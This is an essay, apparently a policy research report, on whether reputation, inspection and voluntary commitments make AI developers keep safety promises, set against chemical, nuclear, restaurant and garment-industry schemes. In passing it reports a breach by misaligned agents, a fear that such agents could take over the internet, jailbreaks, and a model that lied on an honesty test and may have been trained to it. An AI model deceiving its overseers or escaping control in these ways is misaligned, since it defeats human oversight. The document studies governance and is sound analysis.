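The size of the bond depends on how much the firm values future profit. If *r* is the interest rate, the firm stays honest as long as its one-time profit from cheating is less than (1 + *r*)/*r* times its extra profit per period from honesty. At 5% that is 21 periods of extra profit, but at 25% it is only five. Executives who think their company may soon fail, or that one company is about to win the whole market, will discount the future heavily and so have much less to lose by cheating.

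Klein and Leffler's assumptions overstate the power of reputation in some ways. They assume that news travels instantly and costs nothing, that customers never forget, and that a disgraced firm can't start again in the same industry under a new name. They note that the premium has to be higher if customers talk less, forget, or are continually replaced by new ones. In another way the model is too pessimistic about firms keeping their word, because it assumes that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake.

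The bigger problem for safety promises is that customers may not notice when a company breaks one. Klein and Leffler assume that customers eventually experience the quality of what they bought, but someone who uses a chatbot to write emails gets the same emails whether or not the developer tested the model for help with biological weapons. Most of the harm from a skipped test would fall on other people. The threat of lost sales is probably weak unless customers care about safety in itself, so more of the pressure has to come from staff, investors and governments.

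### When rivals break the same promise

A company has more reason to break a promise when its rivals break the same one. If it delays a launch to keep the promise, a competitor may launch first and take customers for good. Breaking the promise also does the company less harm, because angry customers have no better company to switch to and journalists tend to lose interest after the first few breaches.

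Suppose two companies have made the promise in the example and the chance of detection is 60%. Each company does better by waiting as long as the other keeps its word. If one launches, the chance that audiences react to a second breach might fall from 50% to 20%. The second company's expected loss would then be only $120 million, so it would launch too. The companies therefore either both keep the promise or both break it, and one company's launch can be enough to make the other break it.

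Researchers who model AI races often start from a harsher assumption, that cutting corners pays whatever the rival does. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), two developers share a market worth *b* in each round of a race, in proportion to their speed. A safe developer pays *c* for precautions. An unsafe developer skips them and works *s* times as fast. With illustrative values of *b* = 10, *c* = 1 and *s* = 1.5, a developer earns the following in each round:

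| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 4 | 3 |
| Developer is unsafe | 6 | 5 |

A developer always earns 2 more by being unsafe. The full model also includes a prize for winning the race and a chance that unsafe work ends in a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. To see whether safe or unsafe behavior spreads, the researchers simulate a population of developers who race each other repeatedly.

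The Anh Han and co-authors added promises to this kind of race in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021). They worried about over-regulation as well as recklessness, because punishing everyone who takes a risk can slow down useful work where the danger is small. In their alternative, developers choose whether to enter an agreement to act safely, and other developers or an institution punish only those who enter it and then break it. This produced socially beneficial outcomes in every version of a short race they considered. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of this line of work, also describes a follow-up on how the results depend on who competes with whom.

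These papers don't support promises like those of 2023, because the model relies on punishment to make developers keep their agreements. Developers can choose whether to enter an agreement, but it is binding once they do. In the table above, a developer who breaks an agreement with a safe rival gains 2 per round, and a promise with no penalty doesn't change that. To deter a breach, the penalty has to exceed 2 if detection is certain and 4 if it happens half the time.

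The models are also very simple. The overview acknowledges that they treat every developer as either safe or unsafe, whereas a real company can run half the tests it promised. They offer an argument about which kinds of agreement could work, but no evidence about what companies have done.

### When an industry shares one reputation

Outsiders often can't tell a careful company from a careless one, so they blame the whole industry. Klein and Leffler say in a footnote that if customers can't identify who made a bad product, every firm loses sales. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), measured this effect in the American chemical industry.

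They identified 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed someone, and tracked the share prices of 735 companies with chemical operations over the following five days. The company responsible lost about 1% of its value on average, after allowing for movements in the market. Other companies in the same line of business lost value too, and how much they lost depended on the period:

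| Period | Typical loss to other companies after an average accident |
|---|---|
| Before the Bhopal disaster of December 1984 | About 0.3% |
| Between Bhopal and the launch of Responsible Care in 1989 | About 1.1% |
| After the launch of Responsible Care | Negligible |

Gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The chemical industry responded with Responsible Care, a program of safety and environmental promises. Barnett and King tested whether the losses faded simply because investors forgot about Bhopal, and found no sign of it.

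When companies share a reputation, each has less incentive to keep its promises. Suppose that rivals bear $600 million of the $1 billion loss in the example, and the company that broke its word bears $400 million. Even at 60% detection, that company expects to lose $120 million, less than the $200 million cost of waiting, so it launches. The industry as a whole expects to lose $300 million, more than the cost of waiting, so it would gain by making the company keep its promise.

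Companies in this position can police each other, or they can work on the industry's image. Barnett and King's results suggest that Responsible Care did a good deal to improve the chemical industry's image. Accidents at member companies did less damage to the industry than before, and Barnett and King think this was because members had opened their plants to visitors and responded to accidents with reassuring information. That helps companies, but it also means they suffer less from having an accident. Unless the program also made plants safer, it may have left members with less reason to be careful.

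### A promise without inspectors

The Chemical Manufacturers Association was the main sponsor of Responsible Care in the United States. Its roughly 180 members made most of the country's chemicals, and it required all of them to adopt ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain activities but let each company set its own targets. A member had to work on reducing waste, for example, but a plan to use less office paper could count.

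Members graded their own progress every year, and their chief executives signed the results, which did not need outside verification. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never expelled one for falling short.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members became cleaner. They used the toxic emissions reports that American law requires from factories, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of production.

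Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, a test that depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. They therefore warn against concluding that the program made members worse, but they found no evidence that it made them better. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than other companies, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

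Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half in this period, so anyone who looked only at the members would have seen an impressive success. The problem appears only when members are compared with non-members. Evaluators of AI commitments can rarely make such a comparison, because almost every leading American developer has signed the same ones.

King and Lenox offer a plausible explanation for the dirtier membership. Joining made a careless company harder to tell apart from a careful one, and let it cite its membership after an accident. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling took a more favorable view in its 2011 report, which credited executives at leading companies with pressuring the laggards. That pressure may well have existed, but there is little sign of it in the emissions data for the program's first seven years.

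Responsible Care did change later. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes an industry representative who said that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that the industry had added a mandatory security program with third-party verification. According to a federal report that King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the program. If so, outside scrutiny helped, but it was possible only because the law required every plant to publish its emissions.

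### Nuclear operators and their inspectors

American nuclear utilities responded very differently to sharing a reputation. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and gave it the power to pressure any of them. Its founding chairman said, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

The oil spill commission studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. At the time, INPO sent a team of about 20 people to inspect each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They knew what to look for, and the utility could not choose what they saw. They spent two weeks studying the site's data, two weeks at the site and another week or two on the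 report.

A bad inspection had consequences from three directions:

- **Peers.** Once a year INPO's president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and revealed every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. The head of a utility with a 4 had to explain it on the spot.
- **Insurers.** The industry's mutual insurer could see the grades and charged safer sites less. It also required utilities to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight.
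- **The regulator.** INPO told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, about serious problems at particular plants, and the NRC could shut a plant down.

INPO established its reputation with its handling of Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where inspectors reported pervasive problems from 1984 onward, including employees asleep on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the owner's response and kept pressing. The NRC ordered a shutdown, an industry panel convened by INPO condemned the owner's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. This process took more than three years, even with expert inspectors and a regulator that could close the plant.

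The industry's record improved greatly. According to 2011 slides from CSIS, a Washington research institute, a typical plant in the 1980s produced 63% of its maximum possible output and had seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year. Thirty years after INPO's founding, the figures were 91% and zero, and workers' radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. This is weaker evidence of INPO's effect than it looks, because every American nuclear utility belonged to INPO, leaving no comparison group, and the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout. Utilities also had a financial reason to improve, since plants earn more when they run without interruption.

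INPO has at least lasted. In January 2026 it still had 300 staff and about 60 people on loan, according to *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026).

King and Lenox point to several advantages that the nuclear industry had over the chemical industry, including fewer companies, regulation that limited competition between them, and an NRC that stood ready to punish opportunists. The difference in competition matters most for AI. An AI company that delays a model has to worry that a rival will use the time to win its customers, a worry that utilities did not have when they shut a reactor for repairs.

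### Grades in restaurant windows

Restaurant inspections show what happens when customers receive information that only officials used to see. Los Angeles County had inspected restaurants for years, but few diners knew the results. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. Two months later inspectors began to issue cards for restaurant windows, with an A for a score of 90 or more out of 100, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card, and others left it optional for a while.

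Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. They accounted for two changes in the scoring rules and compared restaurants that had received a hygiene grade card with others still waiting for their next inspection, which came at a random time. Hygiene scores rose by 5.3% where displaying the card was compulsory and 3.9% where it was optional. The small gap might mean that restaurants will disclose good results voluntarily if there is a standard way to do it. But restaurants in the optional cities may have expected display to become compulsory soon, so Jin and Leslie are right not to rely on this result.

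Revenue is the most direct test of whether customers react. Before the cards were introduced, changes in a restaurant's hygiene had no measurable effect on its revenue. Afterwards, compulsory display raised revenue by 5.7% for a restaurant with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. A restaurant with a B gained 0.7%, and one with a C lost 1%. These sums are modest, but a restaurant could expect the gain or loss to recur every year.

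Jin and Leslie's best-known finding, that the cards cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%, has not held up well. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26. They found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit southern California before the cards arrived, and that illness was already falling as the outbreak faded. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found nearly identical "effects".

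Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that foodborne illness still fell markedly in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California, though the fall was insignificant compared with the rest of southern California. They suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) disputed this in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, and the outbreak does seem the simpler explanation. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on scores and revenue, so those still stand.

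Evidence from New York City offers some support for grading. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports that after the city introduced grades, salmonella infections there fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state. Given the Los Angeles dispute, though, it would be unwise to treat this regional comparison as proof.

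Grades can also become less informative. The Transparency Policy Project describes grade inflation in San Diego, inconsistent scoring in New York and signs that restaurant inspectors became more lenient over time. An inspector who knows that a C will hurt a restaurant may hesitate to give one, and an AI auditor who could damage a company's reputation would face a similar temptation to be lenient.

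Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, later examined whether reputation kept restaurants clean without the cards. They found that belonging to a chain gave restaurants a reason to stay clean and that the number of repeat customers in an area mattered, as Klein and Leffler's theory would predict. Franchised branches, however, tended to free-ride on the chain's reputation, just as a careless company can free-ride on its industry's. The cards still improved hygiene significantly beyond what these incentives had achieved.

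### Voluntary to join, binding afterwards

The closest real-world counterpart to the agreements in Han's model comes from the clothing industry. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of whom worked in factories that supplied Western brands. Many brands had codes of conduct for suppliers, and auditors had visited factories in the building, but the audits did not cover the building's structure.

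Within weeks, dozens of brands had signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with global and Bangladeshi trade unions. More than 200 companies eventually joined, and the Accord covered about 1,600 factories. No law required brands to sign, but those that did had to make their suppliers accept inspections and repairs, help make the repairs affordable, and stop buying from factories that refused. Engineers employed by the Accord inspected the factories, and the Accord published their reports.

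A union that believed a brand was breaking the agreement could complain to a committee of company and union representatives and then go to binding arbitration. Courts in the brand's home country could enforce the award. Unions brought two cases in 2016, and both ended in settlements, one of them for $2.3 million. The names of the two brands remained confidential, so the contract could make a brand pay even without much public embarrassment.

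By the Accord's own count, factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards from their first inspections when the original five-year agreement ended in 2018, although many were behind schedule. It is less clear how much arbitration contributed. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies had refused to sign, partly because of the legal liability, and set up the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety instead. Unions were not parties to the Alliance and could not take brands to arbitration under it, yet it reported that its factories had completed more than 90% of their repairs by the end of 2018. Both programs inspected factories, published results and threatened to take orders away, and those features may have mattered more than arbitration. The Alliance might also have been weaker without competition from the Accord.

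### What separates the schemes that worked

These cases differ too much for a strict comparison, but the pattern is informative:

| Scheme | Who checked | Who could impose a loss | Evidence of better conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | The members themselves | Other members, informally | No faster fall in toxic emissions than at non-members |
| INPO | Permanent inspectors and staff of other utilities | Peers, an insurer and a regulator | Large improvements, but no comparison group |
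| Los Angeles restaurant grades | County inspectors | Diners | Higher hygiene scores; the effect on illness is doubtful |
| Bangladesh Accord | The Accord's engineers | Arbitrators, and brands that could drop a factory | Repairs to most hazards, though a rival program reported similar progress |

The one scheme that relied on self-assessment has the least evidence of success. Wide publicity seems less important than one might expect, since INPO was among the more successful schemes and never published its grades. In those schemes, the audience could do something specific about a bad result. An insurer can raise a premium, and a diner can go to another restaurant. A member of the public who reads that an AI company skipped a test has no equally obvious response, so a reaction may be unlikely even when the news is widely reported.

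The damage to reputation also has to fall on the company that broke its word. Hygiene grades in restaurant windows help customers tell clean restaurants from dirty ones, but membership of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's safety program, made companies look alike. An AI accord that lets every signatory announce that it "has an auditor" could do the same unless the auditors' findings become known.

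All the schemes with better results had some form of compulsion behind them, whether from a regulator, a county ordinance, a contract or the threat of lost orders. King similarly writes in his article for the Tuck School that effective programs use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation to discipline members. The oil spill commission described how the Securities and Exchange Commission stepped back in 2004, leaving the largest investment banks to assess their own risks under a voluntary program. The agency's chairman ended the program in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after Bear Stearns and others had failed to assess what a housing crash would do to them.

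Timing also mattered, because each of these schemes followed a disaster or a scandal, when audiences were unusually ready to react. An earlier version of the Bangladesh agreement needed four brands to take effect, but before the Rana Plaza collapse campaigners had found only two, PVH and Tchibo. While the public was still angry, the nuclear utilities and the clothing brands set up inspectors and penalties that would remain after the anger faded. The White House accord also followed a run of incidents, but its signatories have agreed only to inspectors, not to penalties.

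## Has reputational pressure changed what AI companies do?

AI companies have sometimes changed course after public criticism, mostly where the change required little of them. They have published missing documents, and Anthropic has given evaluators internal access. But four of the leading developers have weakened their most demanding promise, which was to stop if they could not make a model safe. It is hard to tell how much reputation influenced these decisions, because the companies were also dealing with new laws, accidents and competition. The order of events helps a little, because it rules out complaints made after a change as its cause.

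### Frameworks and bug bounties

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in the days just before the summit or during it. No American or European law yet required such a document, so the promise probably affected at least the timing.

Reputational pressure did less for the quality of companies' frameworks. xAI's first framework consisted largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article based on the Midas Project's tracking of company policies. xAI published a fuller version in August 2025, six months late. Criticism may have contributed to that, but European law seems at least as likely an explanation, because duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply that month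 and xAI had just agreed to the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice.

Later improvements are also hard to attribute to reputational pressure alone. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Mistral and Z.ai had also promised at the Seoul summit to publish frameworks, but neither had done so despite more than a year of public criticism.

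Anthropic claims that its example influenced other companies. When it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of the first version in September 2023. This sequence fits what Anthropic calls a "race to the top", in which companies compete to look responsible. But the British government was also urging developers to adopt such policies at the time, as Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* acknowledged, so all three companies may have been responding partly to the same request.

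Bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding flaws, have a similar history. A year after the White House commitments, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported that OpenAI's program excluded problems with its models. Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's programs technically met the commitment but excluded jailbreaks, which are tricks that bypass a model's safeguards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who tracked the companies, said the commitment was worded so vaguely that even a program with many such exclusions arguably complied.

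By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was crediting Meta with bounties that covered catastrophic risks. That is an improvement on what Transformer described, but two years had passed, and there is no public evidence of why Meta made the change.

### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limits. The company had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on significant new models. Journalists at TechCrunch and Fortune pointed out in early April that the card was missing. Google answered that the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available.

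Google published a six-page model card on April 16 and a longer version at the end of the month, about two months earlier than it had said it would, as the model did not become generally available until June. This is some of the better evidence that publicity changed a company's conduct, though publishing early took Google little extra work, since it had presumably done most of the testing already.

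The best-known criticism came in August 2025, when 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. By then the documents had been public for four months, so the letter can't have prompted their release. The signatories wanted Google to define what counts as deploying a model and to commit to a timetable for future safety reports. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

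A similar dispute followed in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, a spokesperson first said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think was running on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had done further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.

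Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, users had access to an undocumented frontier model for seven days. That is shorter than the three weeks in 2025, but Google still hadn't accepted the principle, set out in the parliamentarians' letter, that it should publish the documents when the public gets access.

### Why did Anthropic let evaluators in?

On September 12, 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. The company had made no earlier promise to do this that it could have been caught breaking. Its framework promised outside review of its risk reports only in certain circumstances, and a compliance review about once a year.

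Amodei gave two reasons for wanting AI companies to slow down and accept verification, both about danger rather than Anthropic's image. AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and the Hugging Face incident had shown what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet.

Anthropic's image was under strain that week, however. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, described a media storm over Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Several current employees supported him publicly, including Evan Hubinger, a safety lead. Politicians in Washington were discussing urgent regulation. The dates help to sort out these explanations:

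| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face breach; employees of frontier companies call for tools to slow AI development |
| August 12 | METR staff begin their study of research speed at Anthropic |
| About September 9 | Coxon's resignation becomes news |
| September 12 | Amodei publishes his commitment |
| September 29 | Six companies sign the White House accord, which calls for outside auditors |
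| October 15 | Anthropic announces that METR's employee-like access has begun |

METR was already working inside Anthropic a month before Coxon resigned, so the resignation can't have started the relationship. The resignation may still have affected when Amodei announced the commitment and how much he promised. The Hugging Face incident was both a sign of danger and an embarrassment for the industry, and Amodei could have reacted to either. He also had a commercial reason to go first, since he called on governments to make other companies do the same.

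Other companies followed. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported within two days that leaders of other large AI companies had backed the call. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, but by then it had also signed the accord. Even Anthropic cited the accord alongside Amodei's essay when it announced METR's access, so the example does not deserve all the credit.

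Nolan reported that evaluators would be able to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. In November, Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the key evidence, so it kept the promise only for the conclusions. Most readers of the September announcement probably expected to see more of the evidence.

### The retreat from pause pledges

The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger threshold. Anthropic's change is the best documented.

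Anthropic pledged in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from 2023, to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build more powerful models exceeded its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. At the time, the company called this perhaps the "most notable aspect" of its policy.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic now lists what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risks low, and adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its remaining promises to delay depend on its rivals:

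| Situation | What Anthropic promised in version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no rival is close | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All rivals with such models can make strong safety arguments | Delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their precautions |
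| A rival has one clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A "highly capable" model is roughly one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. The table has no row for the most worrying case, in which careless rivals are level with Anthropic. In that case Anthropic would keep its existing safeguards but has not promised to wait for better ones.

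These promises are also harder to monitor than the old one. An evaluator would have to know what Anthropic did, how advanced its rivals are, and how good their safeguards are. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

The old pledge was less firm than it looked. Williams and Freund's GovAI analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, traces an escape clause that began in a footnote. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Many people still took the pledge as binding. Holden Karnofsky, who had led the rewriting, accepted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

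Anthropic's main reason for the change was that pausing while others continued wouldn't make the world safe. The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company also found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't establish that the risk was high. The RAND Corporation described some of the security Anthropic might eventually need as "currently not possible".

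Another reason Karnofsky gave, which Gallagher quotes, was that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to them could trigger a ruinous delay. He did not think the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgments, but it is a serious defect in a pledge when the company itself decides whether the pledge has been triggered.

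The institute's reviewers criticized the changes at the four companies as a "moving goalpost". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, interpreted the new policy to mean that Anthropic would no longer hold back a potentially unsafe model if someone else had released one first.

Anthropic's argument about rivals is sound but limited, and withdrawing a promise openly is better than breaking it quietly. But Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others raced ahead, had "not yet arisen". It dropped the pledge because it expected the pledge to become too burdensome. Outsiders can't rely much on a promise that a company may withdraw when it is about to restrict what the company does.

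Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already said that some of their commitments might depend on what rivals did. In February 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI's 2023 framework allowed it to deploy only models whose risk it rated medium or lower after safeguards. In April 2025, it added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic was the last of the three to make rivals' conduct central to its policy, although its escape clause predated both changes.

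At Seoul, these companies pledged not to build a model whose risks are intolerable, and the pledge makes no exception for careless rivals. They can answer that the Seoul text allows a company to change its approach if it publicly explains why, as Anthropic did. But the pledge is still hard to reconcile with a policy of building such a model if competitors do.

Anthropic has not restored the pledge despite criticism. It revised its policy three more times between April and the end of May 2026, and in July the Future of Life Institute was still asking it to reverse the retreat. By then Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had endorsed the option of slowing down or pausing together. The institute noted that this would require several companies, in countries including the United States and China, to stop at the same time under verifiable terms, and that no company had offered to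 move first. In November, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He set no threshold, so an evaluator could not test this commitment.

### Thresholds that stood in the way of a launch

Two cases from Gallagher's article concern companies that kept a rule on paper and disputed whether it applied.

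In August 2025 xAI made an unusually clear commitment not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI explained that the threshold didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do. The rate for a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, was 49%. xAI may have worked to get under its limit, as a threshold is meant to encourage, but a result so close to the limit could also mean that it had trained for the test, and the score alone can't show which.

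OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, its first model rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI answered that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. It said it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

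In each case, outsiders used published scores and reports to find the discrepancy. The company then offered its own interpretation of its rule, and no independent body could reject that interpretation before the launch. People are less likely to react to a dispute between two plausible readings of a technical document than to a clear breach.

### Which audiences react?

The best measurement of customers switching comes from a dispute about military use. In early 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. OpenAI then announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use, estimated that American uninstalls of ChatGPT nearly quadrupled on February 28 from the day before. Claude rose to the top of Apple's American app chart.

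Consumers can evidently react quickly, but a one-day jump in uninstalls from a low base doesn't show how many people stayed away or how much revenue OpenAI lost. Anthropic had also dropped its pause pledge that same week. People who moved to Claude were rewarding a stand that had been on the front pages, and few can have been put off by the change to a technical policy. The episode is therefore weak evidence that consumers would punish a broken safety promise. There seems to be no comparable measurement for business customers, who bring in much of Anthropic's revenue.

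Employees have more information than customers and are harder to replace. Amodei says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that "almost without fail", those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

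This is a chief executive's anecdote about his own company's good influence, and he names no practice or company that an outsider could check. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but warns that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice because they know Anthropic values it, which would mislead rival companies about how much it matters to recruits.

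There is firmer evidence that staff care about the subject. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a call for the American government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. But they did not demand that their employers keep any particular promise. Kaplan had defended dropping the pause pledge, telling TIME that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

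Staff also alert outsiders to problems. In 2024 an OpenAI whistleblower told The Washington Post that the company had planned the launch party for GPT-4o before knowing whether the model was safe. Coxon's resignation is the strongest case of staff pressure in 2026 because a major commitment followed within days, but the resignation was probably not the main cause, for the reasons above.

The evidence on investor pressure is mostly argument. Gallagher cites a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would discard their safety frameworks once they became inconvenient. They reasoned that the investors and computing suppliers behind huge training runs would not tolerate commitments that reduced returns. Anthropic's retreat fits the prediction, but Anthropic has not said that investors asked for it. The company was reportedly approaching $20 billion in annualized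 revenue around that time, so the retreat did not visibly hurt its business.

Barnett and King measured how chemical firms' share prices moved after accidents. Nobody seems to have done the same for AI companies. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares when Anthropic changed its policy. Google and Meta are publicly traded, but their share prices depend on so much else that the effect of a change in a safety framework would be hard to detect.

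**Government buyers.** In the clearest case, the Pentagon punished Anthropic for restraint, ending its contract because the company would not drop its limits on how the military could use its models. Those limits were conditions on use, not promises about dangerous capabilities, but other companies could see that Anthropic had lost the contract by keeping them. The Future of Life Institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military applications between 2024 and 2026. Military demand is an obvious reason for the reversals, and reputation with the wider public did not prevent them.

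Anthropic kept its two limits despite the loss, so companies don't always give in to pressure from a buyer. Amodei claims that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company and sometimes doesn't, which seems fair given this record.

Scorecards may also affect companies directly. Max Tegmark told Axios that his institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", and said that more than half of the companies now answer it. He has an interest in believing this, and answering a survey takes little effort. No company has publicly attributed a change in its safeguards to its grade.

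### The penalty for promising more

Only companies that make safety commitments can be criticized for breaking them. The Future of Life Institute criticized four companies for retreating from pause pledges. DeepSeek and Mistral could not be on that list because they have no safety framework, though both received an F overall. Anthropic received the highest grade but also much of the worst publicity.

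A company that is open about changes to its policy faces a larger reputational penalty for weakening it. Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy on its website, with marked-up comparisons for most revisions, so a critic can find a weakened sentence in minutes. A company is much harder to criticize if its framework is vague or it revises the framework without keeping a record.

Other developers may well conclude that strong promises are a mistake. Mowshowitz reported that some people now considered AI companies' safety commitments worthless, and asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. Williams and Freund think people may reasonably have less confidence in Anthropic's new commitments now that the old one is gone. Such a loss of trust also reduces what a company can gain from its next promise.

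Anthropic's response to California's safety law follows the same logic. Shortly before the law took effect, the company published a separate, much less detailed document to comply with it, and kept its detailed commitments in the voluntary policy. Gallagher criticizes this as a way to keep the serious promises from being enforceable under the law. One would also expect it from a company that knows it can be punished only for what it has formally promised.

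Evaluators can reduce the penalty for making promises by grading companies against a common standard, so that not making a promise lowers a company's grade at least as much as breaking one. The Future of Life Institute largely does this, but companies then dispute the standard. Mistral told Axios that the institute's index penalizes open models, whose users can add their own safety controls, and that letting a handful of companies decide in private what is safe is also a risk.

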